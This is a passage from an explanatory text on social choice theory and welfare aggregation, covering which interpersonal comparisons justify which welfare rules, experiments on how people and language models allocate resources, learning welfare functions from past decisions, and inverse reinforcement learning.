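The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison. A comparison of *levels* is a claim such as "Rosa is better off under Z than Wen is under X." A comparison of *gains* is a claim such as "Rosa gains twice as much as Tomas when the team moves from Z to X." A comparison with *zero* is a claim that a plan leaves someone above or below a meaningful neutral point, such as having no access to the computer.

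### Without comparisons, one person has to decide

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that produce a group ranking using only each person's ranking of the options. He wanted a rule that works for any set of individual rankings, always produces a consistent group ranking, and ranks one option above another if everyone does. He also required *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X and Y. Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, the only rule that satisfies all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group ranks one option above another whenever one particular person does.

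Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly people feel does not help the rule as long as each person's utilities have their own unit and zero. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof. Suppose Wen's utilities for X and Y are 1 and 3. Multiplying by 50 and subtracting 40 turns them into 10 and 110, and other choices of unit and zero can produce any two numbers in the same order. A rule that considers only X and Y, and does not depend on these choices, can therefore use only which plan each person prefers, which is the information Arrow started with.

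The result contradicts anonymity. Suppose Rosa and Wen are the whole team, and two plans give them (0, 4) and (4, 0).

1. The plans differ only in who gets which utility, so anonymity makes them equally good.
2. Double Rosa's utilities, and halve Wen's and add 2. The first plan is still (0, 4), but the second is now (8, 2). If the units and zeros are arbitrary, these two lists must also be equally good.
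3. Both (4, 0) and (8, 2) are then as good as (0, 4), so they are as good as each other. But both people are better off with (8, 2), so even the weaker version of the Pareto axiom fails.

Some comparison between people has to enter if the rule is to treat them equally.

### What each comparison permits

**Comparable gains lead to the sum.** Suppose all utilities have the same unit, but each person's zero is arbitrary. The lists (7, 1) and (5, 3) have the same total. Because the zeros are arbitrary, subtracting 5 from the first person's utilities and 1 from the second's doesn't affect the ranking. The lists become (2, 0) and (0, 2), which anonymity makes equally good. The same method works for any two lists with equal totals, and the Pareto axiom then ranks larger totals above smaller ones. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published this kind of argument for the sum in 1977. Without anonymity,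 the designer can also use a weighted sum. Neither kind of sum can give priority to the worst-off, because identifying them requires a common zero.

**Comparable levels lead to maximin and leximin.** Suppose the designer can tell who is worse off but not by how much. Any transformation that preserves the order of all the numbers, such as taking square roots, then leaves the information unchanged. Blackorby and Bossert explain that their conditions of anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity (small changes in utility never cause jumps in the ranking) leave only rules that rank outcomes by the utility of the person in a fixed position, such as the worst-off, the middle or the best-off. Maximin is the rule that uses the worst-off person.

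D'Aspremont and Gevers also gave conditions in 1977 that only leximin satisfies. These replace continuity with the full Pareto axiom, separability and *minimal equity*, which requires the rule to favor the worse-off of two people in at least one conflict between them.

If both gains and levels are comparable, either approach is possible. Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that the only rules satisfying anonymity, the full Pareto axiom, separability and minimal equity are then leximin and rules that agree with the sum whenever the totals differ. Eric Maskin showed in the same year that requiring continuity instead of minimal equity leaves only the sum. Rank-weighted sums also keep the same rankings when everyone's unit and zero change together, but they violate separability.

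**A meaningful zero leads to Nash welfare.** Suppose everyone's utilities are positive and measured from a meaningful zero, but their units are not comparable. Rescaling any person's utilities then cannot change the ranking. Dividing the first person's utilities by 4 and the second's by 2 turns (6, 2) and (4, 3) into (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5), which anonymity makes equally good. The original lists, which have the same product, must therefore be equally good too. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that under these conditions a continuous rule satisfying the Pareto axiom must multiply the utilities, possibly with a different exponent for each person. Anonymity makes the exponents equal, which gives Nash welfare.

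The restriction to positive utilities is essential because, if utilities can also be negative, only dictatorship satisfies the same kind of conditions. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of this result. An assistant that uses Nash welfare therefore needs a fallback that is worse for everyone than any plan under consideration.

Power means other than Nash welfare need more information because they require both a common unit and a meaningful zero. At p = 0.5, adding 5 to everyone's utilities moves the choice from Y to X, and multiplying only Rosa's utilities can also change it. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) use the power mean as the general objective for an AI policymaker, and the parameter values they allow depend on what can be measured and compared.

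| What is comparable | Rules permitted | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and only rankings are known | Dictatorship | Arrow (1951) |
| Nothing, though each person's own gains are measurable | Dictatorship | Sen (1970) |
| Gains | Sum | d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) |
| Levels | Leximin; maximin under weak Pareto | d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) for leximin |
| Gains and levels | Sum or leximin, given separability | Deschamps and Gevers (1978) |
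| A meaningful zero, with positive utilities but no common unit | Nash welfare | Weymark and Tsui |

The table assumes the axioms described above, including anonymity for every rule except dictatorship. It does not list every possible rule. For example, if the only comparable fact is whether each person is above or below zero, the assistant can minimise the number of people below zero and let a designated person break ties. The encyclopedia entry mentions this *head-count rule*, which resembles a simple measure of poverty.

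The socially weighted objective also needs comparable gains, because it adds the agent's own score to the group's average. At λ = 0.5, the assistant originally ran the two short jobs first. If it recorded its own score from 0 to 100 but kept the team's average on a scale from 0 to 10, it would put Rosa first, because that schedule would score 52.5, compared with 48.5 for running the short jobs first and 24 for the third schedule. A designer who cannot justify a common unit could instead multiply the utilities, each raised to the power of that person's total weight. At λ = 0.5, these weights are 2/3 for Rosa and 1/6 for each colleague. Running the short jobs first then scores about 7.9, compared with 6.3 for putting Rosa first and 5.4 for the third schedule, and it ranks first whatever units the assistant uses.

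### Can anyone compare utilities between people?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that science cannot establish such comparisons. Economists had defended transfers from rich to poor by arguing that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Robbins accepted that a person may value each further pound less than the one before, but he denied that any observation could show that a rich person's loss was smaller than a poor person's gain. Arrow took a similar position in 1951, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024).

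Robbins's argument is about what observation can establish, so it still allows comparisons between people as value judgements. A designer can decide that an hour of delay counts equally for Tomas and Wen without claiming to have measured their experiences. This is consistent with Bergson, who wanted value judgements to be stated openly.

Harsanyi thought that comparisons could have a factual basis too. His equal-chance argument relies on *extended sympathy*, which means imagining oneself with another person's position and tastes. He argued that people are similar enough in psychology and background to make some comparisons this way. If two people behave alike in every relevant respect, he considered it arbitrary to suppose that one feels everything ten times as strongly as the other.

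This argument is strongest for people whose circumstances and reactions are well known. Two observers can still sympathise differently with Wen, and the method has no rule for choosing between their judgements. Appealing to a shared psychology is also of little help when some members of the group are artificial agents. In the congestion model of Mumcu and Yilmaz, the utilities are comparable because the designer gave all the agents the same kind of formula.

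Sen's position lies between full comparison and none. In his example, even if the emperor Nero enjoyed the burning of Rome, it is hard to believe that his gain outweighed everyone else's losses, and this judgement does not require an exact exchange rate between his welfare and theirs. Under *partial comparability*, the designer specifies a range of possible exchange rates and accepts a ranking only if it holds across the whole range.

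Suppose the designer is confident that no team member's unit is worth more than twice anyone else's. Then X always has a higher sum than Z and never a lower sum than Y, though X and Y tie if Wen's unit counts double and her colleagues' units count once. If the units could differ by a factor of up to three, the ranking of X and Y would be uncertain, but Y would still always have a higher sum than Z. The assistant could therefore rule out Z without knowing the exact exchange rate. Rough comparisons may be easier to defend than exact ones, but they do not always settle the choice.

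### Normalising everyone's scale

Asking everyone to use the same scale, such as 0 to 10, does not by itself solve the problem. Tomas may use 3 for a mild annoyance, while Wen uses it for a disaster. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume common limits of this kind but stress that these limits do not make utilities comparable.

Raw scores are also easy to exploit. If the assistant adds up reported utilities without limiting them, Wen can multiply all of hers by 6. The plans then score 23, 31 and 32, and she gets Z, her favourite. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) gives a two-agent example of exploiting a matching procedure this way. If Nash welfare is calculated from gains over an outside option, such multiplication doesn't change how it ranks the plans, although people can still gain by exaggerating their outside option.

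*Range normalisation* puts each person's utility on a standard scale, with 0 for their worst option, 1 for their best, and the other options placed proportionally in between. *Relative utilitarianism* is the rule that adds up these normalised utilities.

| Plan | Rosa | Tomas | Wen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.83 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

X still wins, and changing the unit or zero of anyone's original utilities no longer affects the result. This is because normalisation relies on its own comparison between people, treating a move from the worst option to the best as worth the same to everyone. If Tomas hardly cared about the schedule and his utilities were 5.1, 5 and 4.9, normalisation would scale up these tiny differences until they counted as much as Wen's.

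The encyclopedia entry describes a related objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Suppose one person is fully satisfied with cheap food, while another is satisfied only with caviar. Setting both people's best outcomes to 1 treats them as equally well off when the first has cheap food and the second has caviar. This may be unfair to the person with modest tastes.

Another problem is that adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan, V, with utilities (0, 4, 2). Nobody prefers V to Z, and two people consider it worse. But V extends the range of Rosa's utilities from 6 points to 10, so each point now adds less to her normalised score. Y becomes worth 0.7 to her instead of 0.5, and the totals for X, Y and Z change to 2, 2.03 and 1.4. The assistant switches from X to Y because of a plan it would never choose. Wen, who prefers Y to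 X, would therefore have a reason to propose V.

This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, but defenders of range normalisation consider that condition too strong. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example with two people and three options. The first person's utilities are 1, 0 and α, and the second's are 0, 1 and α. If α is close to 1, the third option is almost ideal for both people, and if α is close to 0, it is almost the worst for both. Yet without interpersonal comparisons, the condition requires the same group ranking for every α between 0 and 1.

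In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proposed a weaker condition, which lets the agent disregard an option only if some remaining option, or a gamble over the remaining options, is exactly as good for every person. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this condition and their other axioms. The condition doesn't let the agent disregard V, because no gamble over X, Y and Z gives Rosa a utility of 0.

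Brandl extends the result to people who disagree about probabilities. The group then averages their beliefs and adds up their normalised utilities. His model measures each person's range over a fixed set of all possible outcomes. A designer could do the same by choosing reference points for the best and worst schedules in advance. Proposing V would then change nothing, but the choice of reference points would determine how much each person counts.

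*Variance normalisation* sets the scale using all the options, rather than just the best and worst. It subtracts a person's average utility from each of their utilities, then divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how far their utilities typically lie from that average. Everyone's normalised utilities then have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the example, X, Y and Z score 0.96, 0.53 and −1.49.

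The methods differ most when people's utilities are distributed differently. Suppose there are ten plans, and Tomas gives one of them 10 and the rest 0, while Wen gives five of them 10 and the rest 0. Under range normalisation, a move from 0 to 10 counts equally for both. Their standard deviations are 3 and 5, so under variance normalisation the same move counts as 3.3 for Tomas and 2 for Wen. Variance normalisation therefore gives more weight to someone who cares about a single plan. But it also depends on which plans are listed. As before, adding V changes the choice from X to Y, and even listing an existing plan twice alters everyone's scale.

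### Choosing a rule for a system of many agents

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, turn these theorems into guidance for engineers who design shared systems, such as water networks and roads. They recommend that the designer first decide what can be compared between individuals, then choose a rule that those comparisons permit, and only then optimise it. A designer who starts out wanting to maximise the sum must justify comparing gains between individuals, which may require better models, more information from users or protection against false reports.

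Reasons not to compare utilities can include missing data, experiences that are too subjective, and people's incentive to exaggerate. Shilov and colleagues add that refusing a comparison can be a deliberate decision about fairness. For example, a traffic authority may decide that its junctions should not favour drivers who have already lost time elsewhere.

Their first application is irrigation. The value of water depends on each farm's soil, crops and rainfall, so the planner does not compare one farmer's benefit with another's. Suppose farmer i receives xᵢ units of water, each unit is worth an unknown qᵢ to them, and no water is the zero point. If cᵢ is the farmer's share of water rights, the planner maximises

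W = (q₁x₁)^c₁ · … · (qₙxₙ)^cₙ

The unknown values qᵢ multiply every allocation's score by the same factor, so they do not affect the choice. The best allocation divides the water in proportion to the rights. With 600 units and rights in the ratio 1:2:3, the farmers receive 100, 200 and 300. Many places already use this rule, and Shilov and colleagues present their result as a new justification for it.

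A planner who maximised the unweighted sum would need to know every qᵢ and would give all the water to the farm with the highest one. Maximising the product avoids this, but the allocation would stay the same even if water were worth a thousand times as much to one farmer because her family's survival depended on it. Nash welfare therefore suits cases where the planner cannot compare people's stakes, and is harder to defend when one person clearly has much more at stake than the others.

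In the traffic example, 40 long-distance commuters drive through a first stretch of road and then share a second stretch with 40 short-distance commuters. The second stretch has a fast and a slow route. If the planner can compare people's time savings but not their total delays, summing the savings does not determine who should take the fast route. If the planner can also compare total delays, it can give extra weight to the person with the longest delay, which compensates long-distance commuters for the first stretch.

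If the delays are not comparable at all, the planner can maximize Nash welfare, the product of everyone's savings relative to the traffic that would arise without control. Each commuter then uses the fast route half of the time. This approach requires a weaker independence condition, which lets the ranking of two outcomes also depend on a fixed reference outcome. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) derives Nash welfare in the same way, assuming that urgency is not comparable between users.

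Shilov and colleagues also restrict what designers may conclude from a welfare score. In the example, the sum for X is 12.5% higher than for Y. If 5 is added to Wen's utilities, it is 9.5% higher, so the percentage is meaningful only if the zeros are. Moving from Z to X still improves the sum 1.5 times as much as moving from Z to Y. With Nash welfare, ratios are meaningful once the zeros are fixed, so Y's score is 1.8 times X's even if Rosa's unit changes.

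Adding the same amount to everyone's costs changes the *price of anarchy*, a common measure of how much a group loses when its members each pursue their own interests. For costs, it is the group's cost in the worst stable outcome divided by the lowest possible cost. Suppose drivers take 30 minutes when they choose their own routes and 20 when a planner coordinates them, so the ratio is 1.5. If the model also includes an hour on an access road that everybody has to use, the times become 90 and 80 minutes and the ratio falls to 1.125, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

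*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring each traveller's saving relative to the cost at which they would give up the trip. In its case study of Zurich's road network, the same tolls could look substantially more or less efficient depending on which comparisons were assumed. A change of unit can also affect the result, as *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) shows with a two-player game. Tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change how the players behave, but it raises the ratio based on the sum of payoffs from 1.5 to 1.625, while the ratio based on Nash welfare stays at 2.25.

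## Which welfare functions do people and language models apply, and can one be learned?

The theorems rule out some welfare functions, depending on which comparisons the designer can defend, but often leave more than one. A designer might then look at which rule people choose when they have to, or which rule language models already seem to follow. The designer could also infer the rule behind decisions that someone has already made.

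### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and both relied on argument alone. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, thought argument alone could not settle the question, because a single theorist cannot foresee how people with different lives would trade off their values in a discussion. They instead ran laboratory experiments in which groups discussed principles for distributing income and tried to agree unanimously on one before anyone knew which share they would receive. Other researchers repeated the first experiments in Poland.

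The groups were able to agree, and by far their most common choice was to maximise the average income subject to a *floor*, a minimum that nobody may fall below. They rarely chose the difference principle or the highest average alone.

We can apply the same rule to the three yearly plans for the shared computer. A floor of 2 excludes plan X, which leaves Wen with 1, and Y then has the highest average. A floor of 4 leaves only Z, and a floor of 1 allows X. The rule can therefore select the compromise plan, which the threshold rule of Hooker and Williams never ranks first. But its ranking changes abruptly at the floor. With a floor of 2, it ranks (2, 2, 2) above (10, 10, 1.9). The designer also has to say what counts as 2 for each person, which requires a common standard of adequacy.

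These results are stronger evidence against the difference principle than against Harsanyi, because the groups chose between distributions of income and Harsanyi's theory is about utility. If the numbers in the plans were incomes and utility were the square root of income, Y would also have the highest average utility.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Across five online studies, 2,508 participants played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four. The other three players in each group were bots, but the researchers told participants this only in the fourth study. Some positions were far more productive than others. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the number of trees harvested by helping those in the best positions. Some participants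 chose the principle before learning their position, while a control group already knew it.

In the first four studies, participants behind the veil were more likely than the control group to favour the worst-off. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times those of the control group in the first study, and 2.6 and 2.2 times in the much larger second and third studies. If half of a control group favoured the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72% did so behind the veil. These ratios measure the effect of the veil, not how popular the principle was overall.

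The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The first study found a large effect with about as many participants, so sample size does not obviously explain the difference. Part of the effect may depend on describing some players as disadvantaged.

Participants then moved to new positions and chose again, this time knowing how each principle would affect them. In the second study, among people who had favoured the worst-off and now stood to gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to gain by switching, the figures were 29% and 33% respectively.

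Participants did not seem to be choosing mainly to avoid risk. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while unprompted references to fairness accounted for 51%. However, participants explained their choices afterwards, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice made for another reason.

Weidinger and colleagues offered participants only two principles, so a participant who wanted both a floor and a high average would have had to pick whichever seemed closer. The results are therefore compatible with those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Both sets of experiments suggest that people who don't know their position give some priority to the worst-off, but neither shows that they would do so however much everyone else lost.

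### Language models as allocators

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how 20 language models share out work. Each model played the mayor of a small town, with instructions to "allocate work opportunities fairly and efficiently". The 12 townspeople were smaller language models of very different ability. In each round the mayor assigned a mathematics or general knowledge question to one of them, who received a commission whether or not the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, the mayor could give the question to someone else. Shi and colleagues grouped the questions into 63 sequences of 50 so that the same townspeople tended to do well throughout a sequence.

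They measured efficiency as return on investment, the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost of producing them. Fairness was one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient received, and the overall score was fairness multiplied by efficiency. They also tested allocating tasks by simple rules instead of by a language model.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
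|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: someone with a top return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 (fairest model) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest score) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

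The scores do not exactly equal the product of the other two columns, presumably because they are averages over many sequences. Every model distributed work less equally than random choice, and random choice had a higher overall score than 15 of the 20 models. Models that people rate highly in conversation did no better. For example, GPT-5-High came last here, although it was second in a popular ranking of chatbots.

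Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but this does not fit their own definition of welfare as the number of tasks a recipient gets. At most, the models favoured the town's output. Giving all the work to the most capable recipient would change who receives the tasks without increasing the total. It could even lower the total, since there would be fewer wrong answers, which can lead to a second commission for someone else.

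The models were not very efficient either. The most efficient one reached 69, little more than half of what the simple rule achieved. GPT-5-High was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3, and a preference for one goal over the other can't explain that. One likely cause is that some models relied too heavily on the test scores in the recipients' initial profiles. For Grok-4, the number of tasks a recipient received had a correlation of 0.88 with their profile but only 0.26 with their actual return. The models also saw only the last three turns of the history, while the rule that scored highest used an exact count of everyone's tasks. Some of the inequality may therefore reflect poor information, or poor use of it, rather than a welfare function.

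The allocations also changed with the prompt. When Shi and colleagues limited the models to a single sentence of reasoning, inequality rose in eight of the nine models they report. They interpret this as a shift towards efficiency, but return on investment rose in only five. In another experiment with ten models, promising a reward for equal distributions or threatening a penalty for unequal ones raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6 or 7 points. The threat affected Claude Sonnet 4 the most, raising its fairness by 0.23 and lowering its efficiency by 18 points. Appeals to evidence or to fairness as a value had much smaller effects.

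The developers released all 20 models between March and September 2025 and have since replaced them with newer ones. No one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on later models, so its ranking is a poor guide to current systems.

### Results from other tests

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared several newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people. In each question, the participant took the role of one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure and judged their own share. The models were stricter than the people. They were more inclined to accept *envy-free* divisions, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share, and their approval fell sharply when a division met only a weaker standard. Envy-freeness requires no interpersonal comparison, because each person judges all the shares by their own values.

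GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as its human counterpart 61% of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4-14B did so 67% of the time. People sometimes accepted a swap that left them worse off but helped another pirate, which the models almost never did. The wording mattered here too, as the models reasoned by different criteria when asked whether a share was acceptable than when asked whether the pirate wanted to swap. The models were judging their own shares, so the experiment does not show how they would allocate treasure among others.

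Language models leaned toward equality in medical dilemmas, unlike in the town. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* reports that all 11 models in its 2026 experiments chose justice over the other principles of medical ethics, such as benefit to the patient, usually by distributing resources equally rather than according to need. DeepSeek-V3 had one of the strongest preferences for justice, at 70%, although a version of the same model distributed the town's work less equally than random choice did.

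The form of the task may explain some of this difference. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that models' allocations did not match what people prefer. Some models also behaved very differently when they chose an allocation from a menu instead of constructing one, so a model that recognises a fair division may still fail to produce it.

A designer cannot rely on a model's answers to questions about its preferences. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 different personas, such as one that cares about the environment. They estimated each model's concern for its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, first from standard questionnaires and choice tasks and then from its behaviour in three games about shared resources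 or collective risks. The estimates from the standard tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict behaviour in the others.

Abels and colleagues also estimate a model's decision flaws together with its preferences. A model may plan only one step ahead, tend to repeat its last action or occasionally choose at random, and each of these flaws can look like selfishness or generosity. The town benchmark does not separate flaws from preferences, so its scores cannot establish which welfare function a model has, if any.

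### Learning a welfare function from past decisions

A designer may instead want the assistant to adopt the welfare function of someone whose decisions the group respects. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study how to learn that function from examples. They assume that the decision-maker maximises a power mean, possibly with a different weight for each person. If everyone has the same weight, only the mean's exponent p is unknown.

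The examples can be scores or choices. With scores, the decision-maker rates each option's group welfare, and the learner looks for the p and weights that best reproduce those ratings from people's utilities. Decision-makers rarely assign such scores, so the other method requires only their choices between pairs of options.

Suppose the computer's previous manager gave everyone equal weight and chose plan Y over both X and Z. Those choices put p between about −3.3 and 0.52. If the manager also preferred (8, 4, 2) to (4, 4, 4), p must have been above 0, because the two options have the same product and the less equal one scores higher only when p is above 0. Together, the three choices would narrow p to between 0 and about 0.52.

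Pardeshi and colleagues prove limits on how many examples are enough to learn a welfare function. When the examples are pairwise choices, the limit for a group of n people grows with log n if the weights are known and with n log n if they aren't. Going from 10 people to 100 doubles the first limit and multiplies the second by twenty. When the examples are welfare scores and the weights are known, the limit doesn't depend on the size of the group.

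If the decision-maker picks the wrong option at random in a share ρ (rho) of cases, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many choices. That is about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

The theorems guarantee only that the learned function predicts new choices of the same kind almost as well as the best power mean would. Even the best power mean could be wrong about many choices if the manager maximised the average while keeping everyone above a floor, the rule most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred.

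To test their algorithm, Pardeshi and colleagues used data from an American nonprofit that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how much each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, valued sending a donation to each possible recipient. Pardeshi and colleagues picked a value of p and a set of weights, used them to generate artificial welfare judgements, added noise and checked whether the algorithm could recover the original values. Its estimates were closer with more data and less noise. When it learned from pairwise choices, its estimates of p varied more, possibly because changing a negative p has little effect on predictions. The test shows that the algorithm can recover a power mean from judgements generated with one, but not that the nonprofit's staff or any other decision-makers use one.

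The learner also needs everyone's utilities as an input. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are never completely accurate, and an error in them can look like a value judgement. Suppose the manager had chosen X over Y. If the manager weighted everyone equally, this implies a p above 0.52, and so little concern about inequality. But a manager who maximised Nash welfare could make the same choice because of bias against Wen, giving her less than about 19% of the total weight and splitting the rest equally between her colleagues. A third manager could maximise Nash welfare with equal weights and still choose X, by wrongly believing that Wen's utility under X was 3 instead of 1. More choices can help to distinguish the first two managers, but identifying the third requires evidence about what the manager believed.

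Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only how someone made decisions. If the manager consistently put Wen last for no good reason, the method would find a low weight for her, and an assistant that used that weight would continue the unfairness. Pardeshi and colleagues argue that limiting the method to power means, which satisfy reasonable axioms, reduces the ethical risk. This limits the form of the function but not the weights, and it permits values of p above 1, which give priority to the better-off. The designer could require equal weights, but the result would then no longer match the manager's decisions. The method is easier to defend as an audit, in which the team learns that Wen's weight has been low and decides whether that was justified.

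### When agents hold different welfare functions

So far there has been one assistant and one rule. If two organisations build their agents separately, each may choose a defensible welfare function and the agents may still fail to cooperate. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert:

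| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum favours Bach, and maximin favours Stravinsky. Nash welfare favours tossing a coin that both can see, because the expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. If player 1 follows the sum and player 2 follows maximin, they go to different concerts and both get nothing, so either player would have done better by adopting the other's rule.

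Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple learning agents on this game and three others, then matched agents from separate training runs. Two of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma, have only one obvious way to cooperate, and the separately trained agents usually managed it. In the other two, the concert game and a coin-collecting game, the players benefit unequally from cooperation. Performance in these games fell slightly when the matched agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

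The size of the loss depended on which agent used which welfare function. In the coin game, a score of 1 means the outcome is ideal by at least one of the experiment's welfare functions. Two agents that maximised the sum scored 0.82, and two that also penalised inequality scored 0.95. One agent of each kind scored 0.12 together in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped places.

Punishment was one cause of failure. Some of the agents followed a version of tit-for-tat, which cooperates until the other player seems to act selfishly and then retaliates. In the coin game, these agents sometimes mistook an action for selfish when it served a different but impartial welfare function, and punished the other player for it.

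As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. Before retaliating, the agent checks whether the other player's behaviour fits another function on the list. If it does, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, making just one player flexible raised the score to 0.91 or 0.69, depending on which player it was. In the concert game, the players failed to coordinate only if their lists had no function in common.

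But flexible agents are easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts two welfare functions will follow whichever one is favoured by a partner that accepts only one. Each designer therefore has a reason to list only their favourite, and if both do so, the agents again fail to cooperate.

A better algorithm cannot entirely remove this trade-off. If two agents follow different welfare functions and neither's policy can be exploited, each player gets at most the lower of its own payoffs under the two agreements. In the concert game, that is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. An agent can do better than this against a partner with a different welfare function only by becoming exploitable.

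The remedy also assumes that the agents know each other's rewards and that their designers have listed the welfare functions in advance. An agent that does not know its partner's rewards has to judge from behaviour alone whether the partner is being selfish or following another fair rule, and it may punish the partner because it has misjudged what the partner wants.

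## What can an agent infer about others' utilities from their behaviour?

The queue for the shared computer records what Tomas and Wen do, such as which slots they book, when they cancel and how long they wait. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) methods try to work out people's goals from records like this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function* that scores each step, and an agent learns a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total score. IRL starts with a policy and looks for the reward function that led to it. A person's utility for an option is then the total reward they can expect after choosing it.

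### From choices to utilities

An IRL method needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people's choices depend on their utilities. The simplest assumption is that people always choose what is best for them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. There are always many such functions, including a reward of 0 for everything, which makes every policy optimal.

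Economists faced the same problem with *revealed preference*, an older method for inferring utilities from purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies this method to IRL through Afriat's theorem, which gives an exact test of whether any increasing utility function can explain someone's purchases at changing prices. Suppose Tomas pays for computing time and storage with credits. If he buys bundle A when B is cheaper, and B when A is cheaper, he fails the test. If he passes, the assistant still learns only how he ranks the bundles, because any transformation of his utilities that preserves the ranking explains his purchases equally well. Taking square roots is one such transformation, and it changed the plan with the highest sum from X to Y.

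People also make mistakes, so many IRL methods use a model of noisy choice, the *Boltzmann model*:

P(a) = exp(β · u(a)) / [exp(β · u(a₁)) + … + exp(β · u(aₖ))]

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, u(a) is its utility to them, and the denominator adds up the same expression for all k options. The parameter β (beta) measures how consistently the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the best option almost every time. When β is above 0, better options are more likely to be chosen, so a mistake that loses more utility is less likely than one that loses less.

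The assistant can use the formula in four steps:

1. Propose a utility for each option and a value of β.
2. Calculate how likely the model makes each choice in the record.
3. Multiply these probabilities to see how well the proposal explains the whole record.
4. Adjust the utilities and repeat until the fit stops improving.

If a choice affects later ones, the second step also requires working out what the person could go on to do after each option.

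### Strong preference or consistent choice?

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. With two options, the formula simplifies to

ln(P(tea) / P(coffee)) = β · (u(tea) − u(coffee))

The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. The choices therefore show only that consistency (β) times the utility difference is about 1. The person may have a mild preference and choose carefully (a difference of 1 with β = 1), or have a strong preference and choose carelessly (a difference of 10 with β = 0.1). Another year of observation would make the 73% more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

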